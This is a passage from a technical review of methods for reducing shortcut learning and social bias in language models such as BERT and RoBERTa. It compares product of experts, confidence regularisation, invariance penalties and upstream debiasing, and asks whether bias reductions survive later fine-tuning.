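In this example, product of experts makes a pair that the shortcut gets wrong count about 10 times as much as one it gets right, and debiased focal loss makes it count about 90 times as much.

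Debiased focal loss reweights examples and adds no penalty. Researchers usually describe product of experts as a way of combining models, but its loss can also be written as

L = −log p_y + log Σ_k b_k p_k − log b_y

The last term does not depend on the main model. The middle term is in effect a penalty with a fixed weight of 1, and it is largest when the main model favours the same label as the bias-only model.

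### The learned mixture and its entropy penalty

Product of experts assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut carries no further information about the rest of the example. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built an artificial dataset that breaks this assumption. They added a token at the start of each hypothesis that usually indicated the correct label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model received only the first token. Where that token was random, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction. It assigned the label indicated by the token an average probability of only 22.5 per cent, whereas a model that ignored the token would have assigned 33 per cent.

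Their remedy, the learned mixture, lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each example:

q_k ∝ p_k b_k^g(x)

Here g(x) is a learned, non-negative number. In the artificial dataset, it averaged 1.91 where the token was informative and zero where the token was random. The label that the random token indicated got 34.5 per cent.

This freedom creates another problem, because the main model can set g(x) to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues found that this sometimes happened, so they added a penalty:

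R = wH(r), where r_k ∝ b_k^g(x)

H(r) is the entropy of the bias-only model's adjusted prediction, by the same formula as for attention weights, and w is the penalty weight. If the bias-only model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.39 at g = 1 and 0.04 at g = 2, so the penalty discourages values of g near 0, where the bias-only model has little influence. This is an ordinary added penalty term, but it measures only how much the bias-only model contributes to the combined prediction, not how much the main model relies on the shortcut.

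### Confidence regularisation

Discounting shortcut examples wastes data and can lower accuracy on the original kind of text. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation, which keeps every example but trains the model to be less confident on those a shortcut can solve. An ordinarily trained "teacher" model makes a prediction for each training example. The method lowers the confidence of these predictions where the bias-only model does well, then trains a new model of the same design to match the adjusted predictions.

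The method softens the teacher's prediction by raising each probability to the power 1 − b_y and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the teacher gives 0.96 to the right label and 0.02 to each of the others, and b_y = 0.9, the targets become 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. For a model that rates all three labels equally likely, the training signal is 0.09, similar to that under product of experts, but it falls to zero once the model gives the right label a probability of 0.42. Despite its name, the method changes the target of the loss and does not add a penalty term. Utama and colleagues report a gain of 7 points on HANS with no loss of accuracy on the original data.

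### Gains on HANS and on other datasets

The overlap features in the bias-only model come largely from the paper that introduced HANS, so a gain on HANS shows mainly that the method weakened the shortcut it targeted. A gain on an unrelated dataset is better evidence that the model has learned more of the task. The table gives BERT accuracies from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who also list the results of Clark and colleagues.

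| Training | MNLI | HANS | Ten other datasets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.9 | 61.6 |
| Product of experts | 84.2 | 66.3 | 62.7 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0 | 69.3 | 62.8 |
| Reweighting by 1 − b_y (Clark and colleagues) | 83.5 | 69.2 | – |
| Learned mixture | 84.3 | 64.0 | – |
| Learned mixture with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | – |

The last column comes from separate models, trained on the SNLI dataset with a bias-only model that saw only the hypothesis. Both methods improved on all ten datasets, but the average gain was only about one point. These datasets include questions about pronouns and pairs of possibly duplicate questions. The average leaves out two MNLI test sets that share SNLI's shortcuts, where accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 0.8 points.

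Even the one-point gain may be slightly overstated. For each target dataset, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried seven strengths of debiasing and kept the one that did best on a separate sample from that dataset, while ordinary training had no such setting to adjust.

Removing one shortcut did not remove the other. Training on MNLI while targeting clues in the hypothesis raised accuracy from 77.6 to about 79 per cent on pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but lowered it by more than a point on HANS. Targeting both shortcuts improved accuracy on both tests. This suggests that the methods suppress the shortcuts engineers specify but do not make a model less reliant on shortcuts in general.

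The drop in accuracy on the original data also depends on the model. With InferSent, an older and weaker system than BERT, debiased focal loss raised accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs from 68.9 to 73.1 per cent but lowered it on the ordinary SNLI test from 84.2 to 73.5. BERT lost only one point on the ordinary test. Discounting easy examples avoids a large drop only if the model can learn enough from the hard ones.

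In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) provide the most direct check of whether gains on HANS carry over to other tests. They retrained BERT on MNLI five times with each of several methods, then tested every model on HANS and on an older collection of stress tests. One stress test appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the answer.

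| Training | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 62.5 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 |

Product of experts gained 7.3 points on HANS and confidence regularisation gained 9.5, but neither improved on the stress tests. Results were similar on two other tasks, checking claims against evidence and detecting duplicate questions. Across all three tasks, product of experts raised average accuracy on the sets built around known shortcuts from 50.7 to 61.0 per cent, while average accuracy on the stress tests stayed at 63.1. Confidence regularisation did slightly better, averaging 62.3 on the shortcut sets and 63.9 on the stress tests.

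InterpoLated Learning is a rival to these methods and uses no penalty. A small model first sorts the training examples into those it gets right, which probably fit a shortcut, and those it gets wrong. During training, the method blends the main model's representation of each example in the first group with that of an example in the second group that has the same label:

z = (1 − m) h(x₁) + m h(x₂)

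Here h is the encoder and m is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The blend dilutes the shortcut without changing the right answer.

Its gain of 3.6 points on the stress tests is encouraging. It also raised average accuracy on GLUE-X, a broader collection of out-of-distribution tests, from 69.3 to 72.4 per cent. However, that comparison omits product of experts and confidence regularisation, and the collection includes HANS. Another of the paper's results is a reason for caution. When the researchers mislabelled 5 per cent of the training data, the accuracy of ordinary training on MNLI fell from 84.9 to 41.8 per cent, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise.

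A larger model can also help more than a debiasing method. With ordinary training, the large version of BERT scored 73.8 per cent on HANS, higher than the smaller version with either product of experts or confidence regularisation. T5-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 78.9. But size did not guarantee a good score, since a medium-sized GPT-2 scored only 61.2.

### Settings chosen on the test set

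These methods are meant for use when engineers have no data from the new distribution, but Clark and colleagues chose the weight of their entropy penalty on the HANS test set because HANS had no separate examples for choosing settings. They called this an important caveat, and argued that it was still worth showing how much the penalty could matter.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replied by fixing γ at 2 for their main results. For a fair comparison, they also tried five values of γ on HANS and kept the best, γ = 3. This raised accuracy on HANS from 69.3 to 72.0 per cent but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.0 to 82.8. Choosing γ on the test set therefore added 2.7 points on HANS. The entropy penalty added only 2.2 points to the learned mixture, so its benefit on HANS could come entirely from tuning on the test set.

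Even with γ fixed, the method still uses some knowledge of the test, because the researchers designed the bias-only model's features around the heuristics in HANS. Such knowledge can raise scores a lot. McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training data by about 8 per cent with 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. But the gains did not always extend to sentence types they had left out. When they withheld passive sentences that are entailments, BERT got none of them right, probably because the passives in the added data were not entailments.

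Another option is to choose settings on a separate sample with the same kind of shift. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) chose the entropy penalty's weight this way, using 0.1 for both a language task and an image task. This avoids fitting the final test examples, but still requires labelled data from the new distribution. The problem persists in newer work. Korakakis and colleagues compared the HANS accuracy of four ways of drawing the blending number m, and the one they used had the highest.

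### Invariance penalties

Engineers can also penalise a model directly if its predictions change with the shortcut, without training a bias-only model. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing an irrelevant attribute of a text would not change its prediction. Data rarely contains the same text with and without the attribute, so they worked out statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data and proposed penalising departures from them.

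The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures such a departure as the distance between two sets of predictions. If u and u′ are random predictions from one group of texts, and v and v′ from another, its square is

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

where k is a similarity score, for instance exp(−(u − v)²). The formula compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them, and gives zero if the two sets of predictions have the same distribution. Comparing averages would miss some differences. If every prediction in one group is 0.5, while half of those in the other are 0 and half are 1, both averages are 0.5 but MMD² is 0.13. Adding λMMD² to the task loss gives an ordinary penalty term.

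Engineers still have to decide which groups to compare, and the right choice depends on how the data arose. Suppose reviews come from two websites with different house styles, and the style is the shortcut. If each reviewer decides on a rating before writing the review, the label causes the text. If 90 per cent of reviews on site A are positive and 10 per cent on site B, a perfect predictor that ignores style will reproduce those percentages. A penalty on the overall difference between the sites would therefore penalise correct predictions. The penalty should instead compare predictions between the sites separately for positive and negative reviews.

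Now suppose the label records whether readers found a review helpful, so the text causes the label. Half the reviews on each site are informative. Readers on site A mark every review as helpful, while readers on site B mark only the informative ones. A predictor that responds only to informativeness makes the same predictions overall on both sites. But among reviews marked as helpful, all of site B's are informative and only half of site A's are, so a comparison within each label would penalise this predictor. Here the penalty should compare all reviews on one site with all reviews on the other.

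Veitch and colleagues warn that a method suited to one causal structure may do badly on another. In MNLI, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit an assigned label, so the natural comparison is between examples with the same label. Even the right comparison guarantees only part of what engineers want, because a predictor can satisfy the statistical pattern and still change its answer when someone edits a particular text.

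### Gradient correction and edits at test time

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) compares invariance penalties with a new method that adjusts gradients instead of adding a penalty. The method checks the gradient from each training example against the gradient from a validation set without the shortcut. If the two point in different directions, or if most of the example's gradient comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it, the method gives the example less weight and removes part of its gradient.

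Cao and colleagues tested the new method on three artificial tasks with a model of 3.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first was at least 5. On examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy over the three tasks was 19.4 per cent with ordinary training, about 35 per cent with the invariance penalties IRM and V-REx, and 87.9 per cent with the new method.

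The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it uses 500 shortcut-free validation examples to guide every stage of training. A fairer test would also include ordinary training with those examples added to its data. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper lists 74.2 per cent in its search over settings for what appear to be the same values. The correction step has a flaw too. When an example's gradient agrees only weakly with the validation gradient, the formula removes the component along the validation gradient, even if that component points in the helpful direction.

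Penalties on sensitivity to shortcuts are still used in other areas, such as image classification. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) adds noise to the features most correlated with the label and penalises the resulting change in the classifier's output.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave training alone and correct the predictions afterwards. Their study, from October 2026, used six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. For each input, an editor produces versions with every possible value of the shortcut, such as a biography written about a man and the same biography written about a woman. The method then averages the model's predictions:

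f(x) = Σ_s w_s M(x_s)

where x_s is the version with shortcut value s, M is the model's prediction and the weights w_s add up to 1.

Matton and colleagues proved that, with fixed weights, this average ranks examples in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut. The proof assumes that the edits are perfect, that the label causes the text, and that, as in product of experts, the shortcut and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. Changing the shortcut then shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every text, so averaging over the shortcut's values cannot change the order.

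One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The other was to judge whether a mathematical solution was correct, with the user's stated opinion as the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which one value of the shortcut appeared in 95 per cent of the examples of one class and 5 per cent of the other, then reversed these proportions in the test. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

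| Method | Occupation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no correction | 0.271 | 0.062 |
| Averaging over edits | 0.930 | 0.725 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.688 |

The uncorrected models did far worse than guessing, as expected if they followed the shortcut. The mathematics models scored 0.113 even without fine-tuning, so they already tended to agree with the user. Averaging raised that score to 0.609. On occupations, the models without fine-tuning already scored 0.762, and averaging raised this only slightly, to 0.792.

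Reversing the association is a severe test, but the study reversed the same shortcut that the editor changes, so the results do not show whether averaging helps with shortcuts that nobody has identified. The study also did not compare averaging with a training penalty. Averaging suits attributes that an editor can change without affecting the right answer, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated opinion. It is harder to apply to word overlap, because rewriting a hypothesis to share fewer words with its premise can easily change its meaning.

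## 2021 and 2022: whether the reduction survives further fine-tuning

Engineers have to repeat most of these methods for every new task. Each time they need a workable penalty weight and either a word list, labels for a protected attribute or a bias-only model. It would take much less work to debias a model once and let everyone else fine-tune it without further precautions. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) hoped to "mitigate once" and have the improvement carry over to any number of tasks.

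Their own evidence was mixed. They altered BERT's pre-training with either counterfactual data augmentation or extra dropout, then fine-tuned the model to rate how similar two sentences are. A model without stereotypes would rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession at 0.56 for ordinary BERT, 0.43 after extra dropout and 0.06 after augmentation. But neither method helped when they fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from biographies. Bias fell in coreference, but for that task they froze BERT and trained only a small network on top of it, so further training could not undo the change.

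In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the name "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. If that is right, removing the stereotypes before fine-tuning should make the fine-tuned model fairer.

### A penalty in an earlier round of fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on a labelled upstream dataset with a penalty for bias in the loss. They then replaced the classifier's "head", the small part that turns the encoder's representation into a label, and fine-tuned the encoder and new head on a downstream dataset without the penalty.

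They used six datasets to study three kinds of bias:

- Hate speech detectors raise false alarms over identity words such as "Muslim". The datasets were posts from Gab and Stormfront, and the upstream penalty was the occlusion penalty of Kennedy and colleagues.
- Toxicity detectors raise false alarms over African American English. The datasets were two collections of tweets, and the upstream term was either the occlusion penalty, applied to words typical of the dialect, or an adversarial term.
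- Models rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. The upstream task was to predict occupations from the biographies in a dataset called BiasBios, with an adversarial term. The downstream task was coreference resolution on a dataset called OntoNotes.

No single penalty suited all three. The occlusion penalty was ineffective against gender bias, while the adversarial term ruined the hate speech classifiers.

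For identity words, they used Liu and Avci's formula to measure the false-positive gap on 77,000 template sentences, and they also measured accuracy on harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention identity groups. For dialect, they took 20,000 tweets that were probably in African American English and counted every flagged tweet as an error. This is a rough measure, but they checked a sample and judged 93 per cent of it clearly non-toxic.

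The gender tests also became standard in later work. BiasBios contains nearly 400,000 web biographies covering 28 occupations. A model predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which states the occupation. The bias score is the difference in recall between women's and men's biographies. WinoBias tests coreference with sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a gender-stereotyped job. The pronoun fits the stereotype in half of the sentences and goes against it in the rest, and the score is the difference in F1 between the halves.

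### Results on other datasets and tasks

Jin and colleagues compared debiased transfer with two baselines. Plain fine-tuning starts from the original RoBERTa, without the upstream round. Ordinary transfer includes the upstream round but not the penalty, so it shows how much of any improvement comes from the extra training data. The last column gives the result of applying the penalty directly to the downstream task.

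| Upstream → downstream | Measure | Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary transfer | Debiased transfer | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → Stormfront | Template gap (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | Template gap (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | News accuracy | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| Stormfront → Gab | News accuracy | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
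| Tweets → other tweets | Accuracy on dialect tweets | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Occupations → coreference | WinoBias gap (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

The rows for tweets and coreference use the adversarial term, and the others use the occlusion penalty.

Debiased transfer cut the template gap by about 40 per cent on both hate speech datasets compared with plain fine-tuning. Ordinary transfer, which has no penalty, achieved 70 per cent of that reduction on Stormfront and 77 per cent on Gab, probably because a model that has seen more hate speech relies less on single words. The remaining differences of 1.4 and 1.8 are small enough to be chance variation between the six training runs. The news test gives firmer evidence for the penalty. On Stormfront, debiased transfer was 4.2 points more accurate than ordinary transfer, and each method's results had a standard deviation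 of 1.1 points.

A direct penalty reduced the template gap much further than debiased transfer did, but it lowered main-task F1 on Gab from 49.6 to 43.4, whereas F1 with debiased transfer was 49.9. Debiased transfer may therefore suit a user who cannot accept that loss, or who lacks the labels and word lists that a direct penalty needs. It also did better on dialect than both direct penalties, which made the false alarms slightly worse.

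The gender result is the least encouraging. Training on occupations widened the WinoBias gap from 8.0 to 10.5, and the adversarial term removed only about half of the increase. Debiased transfer therefore produced a less fair coreference system than plain fine-tuning of the original RoBERTa. This was also the only experiment in which the downstream task was of a different kind, since in the others the model detected hate speech or toxicity in both rounds.

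### Fresh samples from the same source

Jin and colleagues also split each of four datasets in half, using one half for the upstream round and the other for the downstream round. The task stays the same and only the examples are new, so this ought to be the easiest case.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary transfer | Debiased transfer | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Template gap | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
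| Stormfront | Template gap | 11.0 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Tweets | Accuracy on dialect tweets | 73.6% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| BiasBios | Recall gap | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

(The paper heads the BiasBios column with the name of the WinoBias score, but the figures match the recall gaps it gives elsewhere.)

Even here, training without the penalty lost much of the improvement the penalty had produced. On Gab, debiased transfer kept 69 per cent of the improvement that a direct penalty achieved over plain fine-tuning. It kept a little under half on Stormfront and BiasBios, and none on the tweets. On BiasBios, it improved on ordinary transfer by only 0.6, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

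The last column addresses a simpler question, which is whether a penalty that stays in the loss also works on examples the model has not trained on. Here it did. That is not guaranteed, as Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, showed with images. They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays and added penalties on the difference between men and women, such as

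R = |L_women − L_men|

where each L is the average loss for one group. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. Both losses are then close to zero, and so is their difference, whatever the network does with new patients. The penalty has nothing left to correct.

The table shows the gap between men and women in the probability of ranking a diseased X-ray above a healthy one, averaged over five diseases.

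| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal rates of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the test images that penalties can make a network less fair, but 234 images are too few to measure fairness gaps reliably. On the validation set, about 45,000 images from the same source as the training set, the penalties made little difference either way. It is therefore safer to conclude that they were useless than that they did harm. The equal-loss penalty, the only one that narrowed the test gap, also widened the differences between age groups.

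In a related experiment on face recognition, the effect depended on the kind of new data. Training the network to separate women's faces from one another more clearly cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but widened it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people outside that set.

The penalties on identity words are less vulnerable to this overfitting. A classifier can label every training post correctly and still rely heavily on the word "Muslim", so the occlusion penalty stays above zero after the task loss has fallen to zero. This may be why Jin and colleagues found a clear benefit on new posts, although neither study compared the two kinds of penalty directly.

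### Several biases in one model

A model reusable for any task would have to be free of more than one bias, so Jin and colleagues trained encoders on two or three upstream datasets at once, with a separate head and bias term for each.

Combining Gab with tweets worked fairly well. After further training on Stormfront, the template gap was 8.4 with the occlusion penalty on both datasets and 11.0 with no penalties, and news accuracy was 83.7 per cent with the penalty and 77.1 per cent without. However, F1 on Stormfront was about three points lower with the penalty. After further training on the second tweet collection, accuracy on dialect tweets was 81.4 per cent, better than plain fine-tuning but almost the same as ordinary transfer.

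Combining Stormfront with tweets was much less successful. On Gab, the template gap was 12.3 with two occlusion penalties, almost the same as the 12.4 without any. With the adversarial term for dialect instead, the gap rose to 21.3, higher than with plain fine-tuning. Trying to remove dialect bias had apparently undone the reduction in the other bias.

With all three biases targeted, one version reached a WinoBias gap of 4.9, the best gender result in the paper. That result comes from a single training run, because the other five runs produced coreference systems that barely worked. A more stable version averaged 8.7, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning's 8.0.

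### Why some of the reduction lasts

To protect the reduction during later training, Jin and colleagues tried freezing the encoder. They also tried a second penalty, β‖w − w₀‖², which discourages the parameters w from moving away from their debiased values w₀.

Freezing the encoder helped in one case. With an encoder debiased on Stormfront, the template gap on Gab fell from 12.2 to 7.8, although F1 also fell, from 49.9 to 45.4. With the datasets swapped, the gap rose from 6.9 to 8.2 and news accuracy fell from 81 to 65 per cent. Accuracy on dialect tweets also fell from 81 to 65 per cent. The penalty on movement generally made little difference or did slight harm. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder cannot learn the features the new task needs, so the new head relies on simple cues, including the biased ones.

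They looked for an explanation of persistence in the gradient of φ, the influence of an identity word on the prediction. A training step of size η on a new loss L changes φ by approximately

Δφ ≈ −η ∇φ · ∇L

so if ∇φ is small, φ can change only slowly. They found that the upstream penalty had reduced both φ and the size of its gradient, and that both stayed small throughout downstream training.

The penalty reduces the influence of the suspect feature, but it does not directly reduce the gradient of that influence with respect to the weights. In the one-weight toy model, the influence is b, and its gradient with respect to b is always 1, so training restores b to its old value at full speed once the penalty is gone. In a deep network, the influence of a word depends on products of weights from different layers. If the influence is φ = ab, where a and b are weights in different layers, its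 gradient is (b, a). If the penalty has shrunk both weights to 0.1, the influence is 0.01, and each weight recovers at a tenth of the speed that b would in the one-weight model with the same influence. This leaves time for later training to lower the loss in other ways. It delays the return of the bias, but a long enough round of fine-tuning on biased data could still bring it back.

### Editing embeddings before fine-tuning

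Steed and colleagues changed the pre-trained RoBERTa model directly, without using a labelled upstream task. They added random noise to its embeddings, replaced all its parameters with random ones to remove its pre-training, or applied SentDebias, which Meade and colleagues call SentenceDebias. They then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from the BiasBios biographies, with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

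SentDebias extends the hard method of Bolukbasi and colleagues from words to sentences. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, start with pairs such as "he" and "she", find real sentences that contain one of the words, and make a copy of each with the other word. They run a principal component analysis on the model's representations of these sentences, which gives a few gender directions v₁ to v_k. They then subtract the components along these directions from every representation h. Steed and colleagues added a multiplier γ to vary the strength:

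ĥ = h − γ Σ_j (h · v_j) v_j

Setting γ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 removes the gender component. The experiments used values from −50 to 50. At γ = 50, the component points the other way and is 49 times its original size, which is an extreme distortion rather than a more thorough removal.

They measured upstream bias by how much more probable the model makes "she" than "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", after correcting for how common each pronoun is. Downstream bias was the logarithm of the ratio of recall on women's biographies to recall on men's. SentDebias lowered the upstream score, but the downstream score hardly changed at any value of γ. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's.

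Removing pre-training did not help much either. Across the 28 occupations, the downstream bias of a model with no pre-training correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary pre-trained model. A model could evidently learn most of the pattern from the biographies alone.

A high correlation shows only that the same occupations remain the most biased, since halving every gap would still give a correlation of 1. At γ = 50, for example, the upstream scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the original scores, even though the bias had shrunk considerably. The better evidence is that the downstream gaps for individual occupations, such as surgeon, stayed about the same size.

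The toxicity results were less clear. Adding noise or removing pre-training modestly reduced the typical false-alarm bias over identity words, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The model without pre-training was also much less accurate (67 per cent compared with 94), so some of the change may reflect worse predictions.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) object to how Steed and colleagues measured upstream bias. SentDebias edits the model's output representations, so it can make "he" and "she" equally probable without changing the associations in the layers below. When Tokpo and colleagues measured bias with SEAT instead, BERT appeared more biased after SentDebias. This weakens the claim that Steed and colleagues had removed upstream bias, but it doesn't show that debiasing a model once is enough. Tokpo and colleagues tested SentDebias,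 augmentation and a gender-direction penalty on two models and two tasks, and none of them consistently changed downstream bias by itself.

### The regression and the rebalanced data

Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias did go together, with a correlation of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause. If most nurses in both the pre-training text and the biographies are women, a model will show the bias at both stages even if neither bias causes the other. They tested this with a regression over all their models:

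downstream bias = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × π + other terms

Here π is the share of each occupation's biographies that use "she", and the other terms account for differences between models and between the test sentences. The coefficient β₁ measures how downstream bias varies with upstream bias among occupations with the same π.

For occupations, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. Because downstream bias is a logarithm, a ten-point increase in the share of women goes with a 6.5 per cent increase in the ratio of women's recall to men's. Lowering upstream bias by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias did for nurses, goes with an increase of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio. The sign of β₁ is also the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

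For toxicity, π is the share of an identity word's mentions that are toxic. The coefficient was 0.376 for upstream bias (β₁) and 0.626 for π (β₂), so upstream bias mattered more than it did for occupations, though Steed and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuning data still had the larger effect. However, the data did not account for the upstream effect in their additional regressions on the ordinary pre-trained model, where the coefficient on upstream bias was 0.57 both before and after they included π. For occupations, including π changed that coefficient from 0.043 to −0.068. The common-cause explanation therefore fits the results for biographies well, but not those for toxic comments.

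Regression cannot show that changing the share of women in an occupation (π) would change the bias, so the researchers tested this by removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. If the regression coefficient β₂ were causal, going from 90 to 50 per cent women should lower the recall ratio by about 22 per cent. But downstream bias hardly changed, and its correlation with the original pattern was 0.94. Rebalancing changes the share of women among nurses, for example, without changing how the biographies describe them.

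In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) found support for this explanation. They repeated the experiments with BERT and got similar results, including the failure of rebalancing. Then they searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she". When they deleted the 75 most relevant words from the biographies, downstream bias fell for every occupation.

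Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity word from the toxicity fine-tuning data, but RoBERTa still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and its biases had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. Without pre-training, the correlation was 0.09. In this case the bias must have come from pre-training, as the bias transfer hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis seems to hold when the fine-tuning data doesn't mention a group and to matter much less when the data contains a bias of its own.

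### Whether the two studies conflict

Steed and colleagues write that their results "tend to corroborate" the earlier work by Jin and colleagues, although the titles and headline findings suggest that only Jin and colleagues believe in upstream debiasing. The claim is sound because Jin and colleagues debiased their models by fine-tuning them on a labelled task. If fine-tuning can overwrite the biases of pre-training, as Steed and colleagues found, then fine-tuning with a penalty should be able to overwrite them too.

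The interventions also differ in how closely they relate to the downstream task. The occlusion penalty changes how a classifier uses identity words to detect hateful posts, which is also the downstream task. SentDebias changes where sentences lie along a few gender directions, which is unrelated to predicting occupations. Earlier experiments with embeddings showed that a model can easily recover gender from the remaining directions.

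Both studies used BiasBios, and their results on it are similar. Jin and colleagues found only a very small lasting benefit there, even when the upstream and downstream biographies came from the same source. They had clearer success with identity words and dialect, on closely related tasks. Neither study gives much reason to expect lasting gains from a gender penalty applied once, before the later task is known.

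Steed and colleagues did not try a penalty in the loss, and Jin and colleagues did not add one during pre-training. So neither study tested adding a penalty during pre-training, which is what a developer would most naturally do before releasing a general-purpose model.

### Relearning during fine-tuning

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, came closer to such a test. They debiased seven BERT-type models with augmentation, extra dropout or the 2021 gender-direction penalty of Kaneko and Bollegala, then fine-tuned every version on BiasBios, sentence similarity and natural language inference. In the inference test, "The accountant ate a bagel" should neither imply nor contradict "The woman ate a bagel", and the bias score compares how often the model gets this right for women and for men.

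All three methods lowered bias on three intrinsic measures, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. After fine-tuning, bias was generally lower on the sentence similarity task but higher on BiasBios and the inference task. In one version of BERT, the gender-direction penalty improved all three intrinsic scores but worsened all three task scores. Of nine correlations between intrinsic and task measures, two were statistically significant before fine-tuning and one after.

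Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to relearning. They measured task bias every 500 steps and found that it rose during fine-tuning in both debiased and ordinary models. Sentence similarity may have been the exception because it involved less training, with only 5,700 examples compared with 251,000 for BiasBios and 393,000 for inference. The inference data also contains about 2.5 masculine words for every feminine one, the most uneven ratio of the three.

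A bias score can rise during fine-tuning without any relearning. A model that has not yet learned to recognise surgeons will fail equally on men and women, so its recall gap starts near zero and can grow as the model improves. Webster and colleagues also saw accuracy and gendered correlations increase together. Comparing debiased models with ordinary ones is more informative. In several cases, the debiased model was already the more biased one early in fine-tuning, which suggests that the debiasing had never affected the model's behaviour on the task.

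Kaneko and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Jin and colleagues. They describe the earlier paper as claiming that fine-tuning does not affect debiased models, and as testing only two datasets, both about gender. This description is inaccurate, because Jin and colleagues used six datasets and three kinds of bias, and claimed only that the effect of debiasing partly survives. Their results on gender were nearly as discouraging as those of Kaneko and colleagues.

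BiasBios was the hardest task across these studies. Webster and colleagues, Steed and colleagues, and Kaneko and colleagues tried six methods or variants between them, on several kinds of model, and none reduced bias on BiasBios when applied before fine-tuning. Both groups that tested sentence similarity did reduce bias on that task. One possible reason is that BiasBios contains hundreds of thousands of biographies, from which a model can learn how men and women in the same job describe themselves. Webster and colleagues add that the test requires equal accuracy for both genders, and that a model may need to know about such differences to achieve it. In that case, a penalty that erases gender could widen the accuracy gap.

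### Debiasing during or after fine-tuning

If later training can undo a reduction in bias, engineers can wait to debias the model until training is over. Liang and colleagues had done this with SentDebias on task-specific models, fine-tuning them first and then removing the gender directions. Steed and colleagues instead removed the directions before fine-tuning.

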